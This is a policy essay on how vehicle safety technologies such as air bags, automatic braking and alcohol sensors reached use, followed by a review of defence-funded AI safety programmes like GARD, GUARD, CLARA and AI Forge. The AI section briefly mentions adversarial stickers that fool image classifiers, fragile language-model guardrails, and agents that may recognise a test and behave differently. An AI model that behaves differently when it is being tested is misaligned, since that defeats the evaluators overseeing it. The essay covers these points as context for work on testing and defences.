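Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said it would let the government control people's cars. The law does not provide for that, and MADD (2026) points out that it does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or the sharing of drivers' data. But the law does not explicitly ban these things, and NHTSA still lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before it can propose a rule. An explicit ban on storing or transmitting the readings would answer much of the objection, and MADD has offered to work with members of Congress on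 privacy.

Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky makes a different objection, that the car would act as the driver's judge and jury. His example is a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car then shuts down because its system classifies her as impaired. This is a reasonable worry about systems that infer impairment from steering, but a sensor that only measures alcohol would not react to a swerve.

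Attempts to stop the rule have continued throughout:

- In November 2023 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to remove its funding. Swonger (2023), in *Statement by Chris Swonger*, welcomed the vote on behalf of the distilled spirits industry, which supports the law.
- In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against another attempt by Massie to remove the funding.
- In April 2026 Representative Chip Roy of Texas proposed an amendment to repeal the requirement altogether.
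- In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny money for the rule and to let the Secretary of Transportation study the technology instead. The committee then passed the whole spending bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026).

A committee vote does not change the law by itself, but a carmaker deciding whether to invest in sensors has to consider that the requirement may never take effect.

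### Whether there was a test, and whether anyone had to use it

The safety cars came with tests that a rule could have used. Engineers can crash any maker's car into a barrier at a set speed and measure what happens to the dummies. NHTSA had the legal power to turn the results into standards, but it was not required to, and carmakers had no obligation until it acted. Requiring NHTSA to publish, after each research project, either a proposed standard or its reasons for not proposing one would have addressed GAO's first complaint.

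NHTSA has had that duty for alcohol sensors since 2021 but still lacks a finished test. A stricter deadline might have led NHTSA to start earlier on the artificial breath device, which it could have developed alongside the sensors, but it would not have made the sensors accurate. Carmakers are in much the same position as in the 1970s, because the law requires nothing of them until NHTSA issues its rule.

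Some sensors may reach production cars without a rule. The insurers' institute plans to add features that address risky behaviour, including impaired driving, to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering adding information about the technology to its car ratings, and a bill in Congress would offer $45 million for the first consumer-ready system. If any of these leads even one carmaker to install a sensor, NHTSA will have a production car on which to develop its test.

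## How air bags and automatic braking reached ordinary cars

Unlike alcohol sensors, air bags and automatic emergency braking were on sale in American cars years before a federal rule required them. Insurers, crash ratings and the prospect of a rule all helped. The safety agency that had paid for air bag research also paid to install the resulting air bags in cars the government was buying anyway.

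### The government as a car buyer

The federal government tried to make cars safer through its own purchases before it had the power to regulate carmakers. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA), its central purchasing agency, required. Combat and tactical vehicles were exempt. GSA had a year to publish standards, and carmakers then had a year and 90 days before the standards applied.

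The General Services Administration (GSA) published *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) two months early, and it took effect in September 1966, in time for the 1967 models. It contained 17 standards, according to GAO, and many drew on existing work by engineering bodies. When regulators had to write the first national standards soon afterwards, they mostly adapted GSA's. They could do so quickly because GSA had already turned general ideas about safety into requirements that carmakers could build to.

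GAO found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in accidents involving 1966 to 1968 models than in those involving older cars. The national standards took effect only in January 1968, so they cannot explain the gains in the earlier models. GSA's standards may explain some of those gains, but state laws may also have contributed. Illinois required front seat belts starting with the 1961 models, and about 30 other states had similar laws by 1966.

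GSA soon found that its buying power had limits. Early in 1968 it bought 3,177 sedans and received only one bid, from American Motors, according to Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*; it usually received three or four. The law let GSA pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, a limit unchanged in ten years, while dealers were paying over $1,900 for the mid-sized models that the government normally bought. The order cost about $4.5 million, or roughly $1,400 a car.

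GSA's old price limit would probably have driven carmakers away even if the agency had asked for no safety equipment. Walberg, who wrote for a fleet managers' magazine, complained that the government kept demanding more safety equipment and would not pay for it, but the figures support only part of this complaint. GAO later estimated that the safety features of 1966 to 1968 models added about $120 to the cost of a car, less than a third of the gap between the price limit and what dealers paid. By 1968 carmakers also had to meet the national standards in the cars they sold to everyone else, so they could not avoid the expense by refusing to bid. Senator Abraham Ribicoff hinted at an undeclared boycott by the three largest carmakers, but the price limit gave them an ordinary commercial reason to stay away.

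The government was also a much smaller customer than its size suggests. Americans bought about 9 million cars that year, so the order was about 0.03 percent of the market, and losing it would hardly have affected a carmaker. A buyer in this position can get extra equipment by paying for it or by giving up something else. GSA was considering compact cars, but these cost dealers only about $100 less than mid-sized ones.

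Once the national standards were in place, GSA stopped setting higher ones for its own fleet. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that GSA again require more of federal cars than the law required of all cars, and that regulators use the experience when they raised the national standards. GSA did something close to this with the air bag in the 1980s.

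### Standard 208 and its delays

An air bag is a folded cushion that fills with gas when sensors detect a serious crash. In a 30 mph crash, the system has about 55 milliseconds to detect the impact and inflate the bag, according to Rothberg. Regulators valued the air bag because, as a passive restraint, it would protect the many Americans who did not wear seat belts.

Standard 208 is the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash. The National Highway Safety Bureau (1970), NHTSA's predecessor, announced that it would require passive restraints in the front seats of all cars built after 1 July 1973. Carmakers could choose air bags, belts that fastened themselves or nets that deployed in a crash. The requirement did not cover every new car until the 1990 models.

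| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Regulators announce passive restraints for cars built from July 1973 |
| 1971 | They extend the plan to all seats, with a new date of August 1975 |
| 1972 | A federal appeals court blocks the requirement |
| 1974 | Congress repeals the seat-belt interlock and requires public hearings before any passive-restraint rule |
| 1975–76 | NHTSA holds hearings; the Secretary of Transportation postpones a decision, then proposes a large trial |
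| 1977 | A new Secretary drops the trial and orders passive restraints, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration revokes the order |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules that the revocation was unlawful |
| 1984 | A new rule phases in passive restraints, with an exit if enough states pass seat-belt laws |
| 1986–89 | The phase-in runs from 10 percent of each maker's cars to all of them |
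| 1991 | Congress requires air bags themselves, in all cars by the 1998 models |

The appeals court accepted in 1972 that regulators could require technology that carmakers had not finished developing. But it objected to the test because NHTSA had not specified its crash dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same result, so a carmaker could not be sure of passing. NHTSA faces a similar problem today with the artificial breath used to test alcohol sensors.

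General Motors sold air bags as an option in some models. By 1976 it had sold only about 12,000, and about 60 had deployed in crashes. Owners had filed four lawsuits, including an $8.3 million suit by a Buick driver who alleged that the bag had failed to inflate in a near-fatal collision. Ten more suits were under consideration. General Motors decided to drop the option, and at NHTSA's hearings in May 1975 it cited the programme's failure to argue against a mandate. More than fifty witnesses spoke over five days. Insurers and air bag suppliers wanted a mandate, but the car industry firmly opposed one.

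In 1981 the new administration revoked the rule shortly before it was due to take effect. NHTSA reasoned that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could unhook, so the rule might save few lives. Insurers challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had not justified it. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring air bags.

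Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued the replacement passive-restraint rule in 1984. It would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed seat-belt laws that met its criteria. Many states passed belt laws, but enough of those laws fell short of the criteria for the federal rule to survive. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and a long-standing supporter of air bags, wrote in 1988 that legislators in California and elsewhere had passed laws that fell short because they wanted air bags as well. The condition therefore helped produce both belt laws and a passive-restraint rule, although Dole's critics had seen it as a way to avoid requiring passive restraints.

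### The Ford Tempo order

While the courts and regulators argued, GSA looked for cars with air bags. Nader wrote that he had persuaded its head, Gerald Carmen, at a 1982 meeting. Carmen was also pressing carmakers for better windscreens, tougher bumpers and high-mounted brake lights on the agency's 84,000 vehicles. Nader reported in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer* that General Motors opposed the air bag specification and that Ford was willing to meet it. Ford was the only bidder, as American Motors had been in 1968, but this time the government was willing to pay more.

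GSA ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos, compact family sedans, from the 1985 model year. NHTSA paid the extra cost of a driver's air bag, which GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) estimated at $1,050 per car. That comes to about $5.3 million. Under a second project, a private firm fitted air bags to police cars already in service. When the first Tempos arrived, Dole (1985), in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, said she hoped the order would encourage carmakers to offer air bags to the public and encourage private companies to buy them for their fleets.

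The insurers Travelers, Allstate, State Farm and USAA bought Ford Tempos with air bags, partly to stimulate the market and partly to protect their own staff. The Defense Department took 300 of the 1985 cars. In 1987 the General Services Administration bought 1,500 more for $12 million, or $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

NHTSA investigated the crashes. Backaitis and Roberts (1987), in *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars*, covered 112 crashes in which a bag had deployed, and 103 of the drivers had no injury or only a minor one. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, brought the record up to date:

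| | Federal Tempos | Police cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cars originally in service | 6,800 | 539 |
| Estimated distance driven | 250 million miles | 65 million miles |
| Crashes in which a bag deployed | 126 | 41 |
| Drivers with moderate or serious injuries in those crashes | 11 | 3 |
| Drivers with severe, critical or fatal injuries in those crashes | 0 | 0 |

One driver died when their Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 mph. The crash destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could act, so the air bag did not inflate. The investigators judged that no restraint could have saved the driver.

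These results could not show how many lives air bags would save, as GAO had warned before the first car arrived. The worst crash with a deployment involved a change in speed of only about 25 mph, and many of the drivers might have escaped serious injury with a belt alone. The fleet gave much better evidence about reliability. Opponents had worried that bags would go off for no reason and startle drivers into crashing. In 315 million miles, bags went off for no reason twice, both times in empty parked cars, and the manufacturers changed their designs afterwards. In one case, a dashboard light had already indicated the fault.

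### A purchase paid for as research

The Tempo order was both a real purchase of cars and a funded trial of air bags. GSA needed sedans anyway, and federal employees drove these on ordinary business for years. But NHTSA paid for the air bags, and GAO found that NHTSA could legally do so because the project counted as research and development. GAO listed the project's aims as learning whether carmakers could produce the bags, whether the bags were reliable, and whether fleet drivers would accept them.

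Under this arrangement, GSA did not have to buy fewer cars to get safer ones, a trade-off that the manager of the fuel-truck programme would face. The order therefore did not test whether GSA valued air bags enough to pay for them from its own budget. The 1987 purchase looks more like ordinary buying, although NHTSA still counted those cars as part of its sponsored fleet. Neither order committed the government to air bags in all its later cars.

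The order gave Ford a reason to engineer an air bag for an inexpensive model and build several thousand of them. The cost per car was high partly because so few were built. In 1976 Rothberg reported estimates of $100 to $348, and in 1988 Nader expected mass-produced bags for the whole front seat to cost less than $300. A private buyer asked to pay $1,050 for an air bag on a cheap sedan would probably have declined.

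### What moved Ford and Chrysler

Nader believed that GSA's order set off competition among carmakers. Ford began offering air bags as an option on the Tempo and its sister model, the Mercury Topaz. By early 1988, nine of the seventeen largest carmakers offered air bags on at least one model. Then Chrysler announced that it would make a driver's air bag standard on six car lines. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had written in his 1984 autobiography that he had been speaking out against air bags for almost twenty years.

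Federal regulation explains the dates at least as well. The federal phase-in required passive restraints in 10 percent of each maker's 1987 cars and 25 percent of its 1988 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). The share was due to rise to 40 percent for 1989 and 100 percent for 1990. When Chrysler made its announcement, it had about two years to put some kind of passive restraint in every car it sold.

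For Ford, the order probably mattered more. By early 1984, before Dole issued her rule, Ford had agreed to supply the bags. The Supreme Court had already told NHTSA to reconsider the matter, so Ford may have been preparing for a rule it thought likely. But General Motors faced the same prospect and opposed the order. In the mid-1980s Nader counted about 9,000 Tempos and Topazes with air bags on the road. The government had bought more than half of them, so without its order Ford would have had a very small market in which to gain experience.

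The order's direct effect on Chrysler is harder to see. By early 1988, nearly 300,000 cars in the United States had a driver's air bag. Most were Mercedes, and about 2 percent were the government's. The rule alone doesn't explain Chrysler's choice of air bags either, because automatic belts would have satisfied it, and Chrysler used them for front passengers in some of the same cars. Competition may have decided which restraint the company picked, and so may insurance discounts. New York required insurers to take at least $50 a year off the premium for a car with air bags, and over the life of the car that discount could repay much of the cost of the bags.

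The rule probably made carmakers install something, and the fleet order probably made it easier for them to choose air bags. Without the rule, the order would have had little effect, because a few thousand government cars were unlikely to persuade the whole industry after General Motors' experience with its air bag option. Automatic belts remained common until the 1991 law specifically required air bags.

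### The argument for belts

In 1976 Rothberg thought NHTSA had been reckless to order passive restraints, mainly because it had done so when experimental results were scarce and inconclusive. Both sides at the 1975 hearings were still calling for data from cars in real use, and he asked why NHTSA had not begun collecting such data when it postponed the rule. He also thought it naive to expect a legal deadline to speed up engineering, and would have preferred money or other incentives.

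His other argument was that seat belts were the better value. NHTSA's own analyses found that a three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest, was at least as safe as an air bag, more reliable and more cost-effective. Air bags did little in side impacts and rollovers, and people would still need a belt. The bags might also endanger anyone out of position, especially a child. One industry specialist calculated that even if 99.4 percent of bags worked, 66,000 cars a year would leave the factory with a defective one.

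The comparison wrongly assumed that everyone would wear the belt. Few people did, and Congress had just repealed the interlock requirement meant to make them. An advocate of air bags could fairly reply that regulators had to protect drivers as they actually behaved.

Later events supported the critics on several points. State laws eventually raised belt use to around 90 percent, which few people would have predicted in 1976. NHTSA estimated that belts saved nearly 15,000 lives in 2017 and frontal air bags about 2,800. The warning about children was also right. Between 1990 and 2008, air bags that inflated in low-speed crashes killed about 290 people, many of them children in the front passenger seat. Most of these air bags were early designs. In response, carmakers made bags that inflate less forcefully, and officials told parents to put children in the back.

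The Tempo trial could not have revealed this danger because its cars had a bag only on the driver's side and the drivers were adults at work. The half-million-car trial proposed in 1976 might have revealed it earlier if it had included enough passenger bags and ordinary families. Rothberg's call for fleet data therefore still looks sound, but that does not mean regulators should have given up on a mandate. Air bags have since saved tens of thousands of lives, far more than they have taken, and General Motors' optional air bags had shown how slowly the technology might spread without a mandate.

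### Automatic braking: ratings and a voluntary promise

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Carmakers spread it through most of the American market without a mandate. The insurers' institute, IIHS, began rating front-crash prevention systems in 2013, which gave carmakers a public score to compete over. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise that at least 95 percent of their new cars, vans and pickups would have automatic braking. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds.

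All 20 companies kept the promise. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that Stellantis, the last to do so, had fitted the system to all its heavier pickups and vans built in the year to August 2026. Only five of the 20 companies sell vehicles in that heavier class in the United States. The promise set no separate target for that class, so a company could have left a larger share of its heavy vehicles unequipped and still kept the promise if enough of its lighter ones had the system.

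The promise was achievable partly because it required only modest performance. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. It did not have to prevent the crash or recognise pedestrians. Even so, a car that slows from 25 to 15 mph before impact loses 64 percent of its kinetic energy.

Even these early systems prevented many crashes. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, reported in 2017 that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them. In 2025 PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the government, found a reduction of 49 percent. The reduction grew from 46 percent in 2015 to 2017 models to 52 percent in 2021 to 2023 models. Cicchino found in 2022 that systems able to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 percent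 overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night.

IIHS has since made good ratings harder to earn. It introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added a version in the dark. In 2024 it replaced the original vehicle test with one that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. Carmakers improved their systems in response. The institute has an interest in crediting its own tests, but the promise gave companies no reason to go beyond a 10 mph reduction in speed, so something else must have pushed them to do so.

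Ratings can also introduce features that no rule covers. In May 2026 NHTSA proposed expanding the technologies it recommends in its car ratings to include rear automatic braking that can avoid pedestrians, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). This technology is very close to the sensor that would protect the cleaner behind the fuel truck, but the ratings cover new cars, not a defence ministry's trucks.

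### The 2024 rule and its postponement

In a 2021 law, Congress ordered performance standards for both crash-avoidance technology and technology to prevent drunk driving. NHTSA issued the braking rule in 2024. Unlike with the drunk-driving standard, it already had production cars to test and years of crash data. The table compares the braking rule with the earlier promise, using details from *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) and from IIHS.

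| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95 percent of new vehicles from 20 makers | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 5 or 10 mph in low-speed tests | Avoid contact completely at up to 62 mph |
| Highest speed at which the brakes must act | 25 mph (the faster test) | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detection in daylight and darkness |
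| Deadline | 2023, or 2026 for heavier vehicles | September 2029 for most makers |

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers objected that it was too demanding. A car at 62 mph has about six times the energy it has at 25 mph, and the rule requires the system to slow the car enough to avoid any contact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in one pedestrian test and clarified the requirements for warnings, but it rejected most of the requests. The alliance's president called this "a disastrous decision". The alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed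 the rule.

The administration has kept the rule but wants to delay it. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the one for small manufacturers to 2032. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA says the technology has not improved as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on false alarms and on the danger that unexpected braking could cause the driver behind to crash. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final decision.

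Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of insurers, consumer groups and medical organisations, said that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the industry had over five years to comply. It also found it odd that the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while postponing the same technology for everyone else.

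The 90 percent figure does not rebut NHTSA's argument, because a car can have automatic braking and still fail at 62 mph. NHTSA's tests don't settle the matter either, because they show 2025 models falling short of a standard that was not due to apply until four years later, and carmakers often leave such changes until a redesign. If NHTSA's original estimate is right, two years' production of less capable cars could eventually lead to about 700 more deaths, though fewer if ratings lead carmakers to improve their systems in the meantime. NHTSA would need to show that false braking or rushed engineering would do comparable harm, and it has only now asked for the data.

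The carmakers' voluntary promise spread automatic braking faster than the rule could, but the rule was better suited to setting a higher standard. In 2016 NHTSA estimated that the promise would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could. That was an underestimate, since most cars had the system at least six years before the rule's first deadline. But companies tend to promise voluntarily only what they expect to manage, and no carmaker had promised that its cars would stop for a pedestrian in the dark.

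### London's bus contracts

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has more influence over its suppliers than GSA had over carmakers in 1968. Private companies run most of London's buses under contract, and TfL specifies what the vehicles must have. In 2015 it began a trial of intelligent speed assistance on 47 buses on two routes. The system uses a digital map of speed limits to stop the driver from accelerating beyond the limit. During the trial the buses stayed within the limit 97 to 99 percent of the time.

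TfL then required the system on new buses, and in 2018 included it in a wider Bus Safety Standard that also covers features such as better mirrors and less slippery floors. TfL had sponsored the trial and also controlled the contracts, so it could act on a successful result without first convincing another office that the system was useful. Bus companies could include the cost in their bids, and each knew that its competitors had to do the same. London also has thousands of buses, enough for a British manufacturer to design a model around the city's specification.

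The trial measured speed and involved too few buses to show a change in deaths or injuries. Lower speeds very probably reduce both, but a bus that keeps to 20 mph can still hit someone who steps off the kerb. The requirement also applied first to new vehicles, so for years passengers' protection depended on the age of their bus, much as soldiers' protection depended on the age of their Humvee.

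## AI safety research paid for by defence agencies

DARPA has paid for several programmes meant to make AI safer, and the Army began a smaller project in January 2026. Another Pentagon office took over some of DARPA's test software and kept developing it. But there is no clear public evidence that any military AI system has had to pass a test from these programmes before going into use.

| Programme | Intended product | Known cost | Delivered | Known users |
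|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, 2017–21 | AI systems that can explain their decisions | Total unclear | Research systems and studies of users | Mainly researchers |
| Assured Autonomy, from about 2018 | Mathematical guarantees for vehicles that use machine learning | Total unclear | Tools tried on air, land and undersea vehicles | Research and test teams |
| GARD, about 2019–24 | Defences against inputs made to fool a model | $10 million requested for fiscal year 2024; total unclear | Free test software, data and training material | The Pentagon's AI testing programme, and anyone who installs the software |
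| GUARD (Army), 2026 | Software that detects unwanted AI behaviour | Up to about $6.3 million | Still in development | None yet |
| CLARA, 2026 | AI that combines machine learning with logical proof | Up to $2 million per project | Still in development | None yet |

The totals for the three older programmes are hard to find because DARPA groups projects into broad lines in its budget papers. One line, for information and communications technology, came to $405 million in fiscal year 2019, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019).

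### Explanations and mathematical guarantees

A system trained on examples can give a good answer without anyone knowing how it got there. DARPA planned its Explainable AI program in 2015 to help users understand such systems, trust them appropriately and manage them (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems that could produce explanations of their answers, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

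One finding was that people tend to trust an AI system too much if their first experiences with it go well, and too little if they go badly. Matt Turek, who ran the programme in its last years, described this in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event. A military instructor could use the finding without buying anything, so some of the programme's benefits may never appear in purchase records.

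Turek thought the programme had advanced the field but that a lot of work remained. DARPA's plans for new research support the second point. In *AI Forge* (2026), the agency is still looking for ways to turn "academic proofs-of-concept" into methods that operators can use to predict and audit what a model does.

The goal of Assured Autonomy was to provide safety guarantees for vehicles that learn from data. Some of its tools searched for conditions in which the learned parts would behave unsafely, before the vehicle went into use. Others checked for unfamiliar inputs or departures from a mathematical model while the vehicle was running, and could trigger a safe response.

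After 18 months of research, Boeing tried some of the tools on a small aircraft taxiing on an airfield. It detected and avoided an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured its camera. Other teams tested an Army off-road vehicle and an undersea vehicle. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the programme's manager said that important work remained before any of this could be used in the real world. Researchers later tested a learned system for avoiding other aircraft in a real aeroplane. Turek presented this as proof that such guarantees were possible, but did not mention a product that used them. The tools may still find a buyer, since Auto GCAS also flew long before anyone paid to field it.

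### What GARD built

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) dealt with a weakness that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can sometimes make a model classify a tank as a school bus by adding noise to an image or putting a specially designed sticker on an object.

Existing defences usually worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them in simple ways that had little to do with security. GARD sought defences against broad categories of attack, along with more realistic tests. DARPA's *GARD* lists four products that the programme released to the public:

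- Armory, a test bed for measuring how well a defence holds up under repeatable attacks.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical stickers that fool object detectors.
- Training material from Google Research, with examples of common approaches to defence.

IBM created the toolbox, and GARD later improved it. DARPA (2021) wanted to make it "a definitive standard for users". Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said the tools were for developers in the military, the rest of government and private companies, and that a related programme would deal more specifically with the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quotes him as hoping "that all systems are safe". GARD therefore avoided the narrow single-customer specifications that seem to have held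 back some Air Force research, but no customer had promised to use its results.

### Handed over, available and required

GARD's handover was more substantial than many. In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. DARPA requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

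Development had already begun to move in 2023. Two Six Technologies, the firm that built Armory, copied it into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), the CDAO's programme for AI test software. According to the firm's *Armory open-source strategy*, the copy soon differed radically from the original, and the firm planned to replace the original with it publicly by the end of the year. The successor carries acknowledgements of both a DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC. IBM also worked with JATIC to adapt the toolbox to military uses such as drones and surveillance. The people who knew the research software best therefore kept working on it under a new sponsor.

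The tools were also in demand, a factor GAO had found important in DARPA's successful transitions. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) reported widespread interest among military programmes in shared testing infrastructure. It also reported that the Pentagon's AI testers lacked experience and that tools were hard to adapt to different missions.

Anyone can install the new version of Armory with a single command, according to Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* offers JATIC's software to military programmes, laboratories, companies and universities. But availability shows little about use, because the public would not know whether a contractor tested every model with the software or never installed it.

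There is much less evidence that anyone has to use the tools. The CDAO describes JATIC as a way to enable and speed up testing, and does not mention a requirement to use it. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), presented GARD's products on its website as resources for researchers, not as tests that a weapon must pass.

A GAO review in October 2026 gives some idea of how often written safety conditions apply to military AI. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said no requirement matched the principles of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had reported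 378 AI uses by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so ten selected cases cannot show how common the problem is. They also do not rule out that some contract, perhaps a classified one, requires tests like GARD's.

Armory can measure how much worse a model performs under a given attack, but a manager who wanted to require such a test would also have to decide how much worse is acceptable. The limit should be stricter for a system that picks out targets than for one that forecasts demand for spare parts. The CDAO could supply the same software for both, but each programme would need its own requirement.

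### Models that change during the research

Explainable AI began in May 2017, a month before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after Explainable AI had ended and while GARD was still running. By the time GARD's tools reached the CDAO, many offices most wanted to buy systems quite different from those DARPA had in mind at the start.

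GARD remains relevant because the Pentagon still uses models that analyse images, including Maven, its best-known AI system, which finds objects in pictures and video. GARD's methods suit this work, whether or not Maven has had to pass GARD's tests.

Explainable AI fared worse. A language model can readily explain its answer, but Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek, pointed out that the explanation often bears no resemblance to the real cause of the answer. A programme to make AI explain itself would now have to start by checking whether the explanation was true.

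Frequent updates also make test results go out of date, since a supplier can replace a model while an agency is still writing its test report. AI Forge calls for ways to record exactly which model is running and to compare its behaviour with that of the previous version. Without them, an agency might rely on a certificate for a model it no longer uses.

DARPA has responded by making some of its plans more flexible, and it intends to revise AI Forge's research agenda every six months. CLARA's first phase is due to last 15 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA (2026) set a start date of 22 June 2026, so that phase would end in September 2027. If a military office then had to wait almost two years for purchase money, it could not buy the result until mid-2029. Shorter research phases help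 DARPA choose current problems, but they do not shorten the wait for purchase money.

### From image classifiers to language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can count how often it is wrong. A language model can write almost anything, so the tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. An AI agent can also take a long series of actions, so the mistake that caused a failure may have happened many steps earlier.

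The example included with the new Armory tests a classifier of food photographs. This is a sensible way to teach the software, but a good result on such a task would be weak evidence about an agent with access to military email. Turek said in 2024 that the guardrails on language models "break down pretty easily" and were not good enough for military use.

DARPA's later plans suggest that much of the older work did not carry over directly. AI Forge's three main subjects are robustness against attack, interpretability and control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set). It also warns that today's tests do not credibly predict how agents will perform in practice, partly because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem GARD's researchers did not face with an image classifier.

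GARD's use of repeatable attacks, shared data and realistic scenarios is as valuable for testing an agent as for testing a classifier. But a buyer who wants to require a test for language models could not simply write "must pass Armory" into a contract, because the test would need new attacks and measures of failure.

### The programmes of 2026

The Army's GUARD (Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense) project is separate from the similarly named GARD. The research organisation Battelle is to build software that maps the links between an AI system's inputs, its actions and the events that follow. Testers could use the map before, during and after field trials to look for unplanned behaviour, and the software would produce a "risk profile" of the system.

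DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's 'unpredictable behaviors' and safeguard autonomous systems* puts the prototype agreement at about $6.3 million if the Army pays for every stage. The award notice also mentions other prototype work, including launchers and warhead parts, so it is unclear how much of the money is for AI safety.

GUARD has two advantages over GARD. The service that sponsors it also buys autonomous systems, and the Army expects to award further contracts without a new competition if the prototype succeeds. But buying the software would not require programme managers to act on its findings. An official could read a worrying risk profile and accept the risk, as officials already do with other hazards.

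DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) argues that adding safeguards to a finished language model gives only weak assurance. The programme aims to combine machine learning and logical reasoning from the start, so that people can check a system's conclusions using proofs.

If DARPA is right, CLARA's approach may produce AI that is safer but harder to sell. In this respect, CLARA is more like the Orange Book's A1 class than C2. An AI company could not adopt the approach with a small update and would need a customer large enough to justify a different kind of product.

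AI Forge tries to involve customers early. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing. In January 2026 they brought eight leading AI companies together with AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA says industry has neglected these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff.

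That is a good reason for public funding, but companies may also have little commercial reason to use the results. The agencies' agreement on research topics does not commit them to buy anything. Being named as a possible user in the Rapid Innovation Program did not commit anyone to buy either.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

One safeguard made with a government agency did reach a widely used product quickly. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests and had already begun using the classifier on conversations with Claude, its AI model.

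The NNSA knew which kinds of information were dangerous, including some it could not publish, and Anthropic controlled the product. Once Anthropic decided to use the classifier, it did not need a purchasing office, a rewritten military requirement or a production budget. Anthropic also had its own reasons to want the classifier, since helping someone build a nuclear weapon would be disastrous for the company as well as for everyone else.

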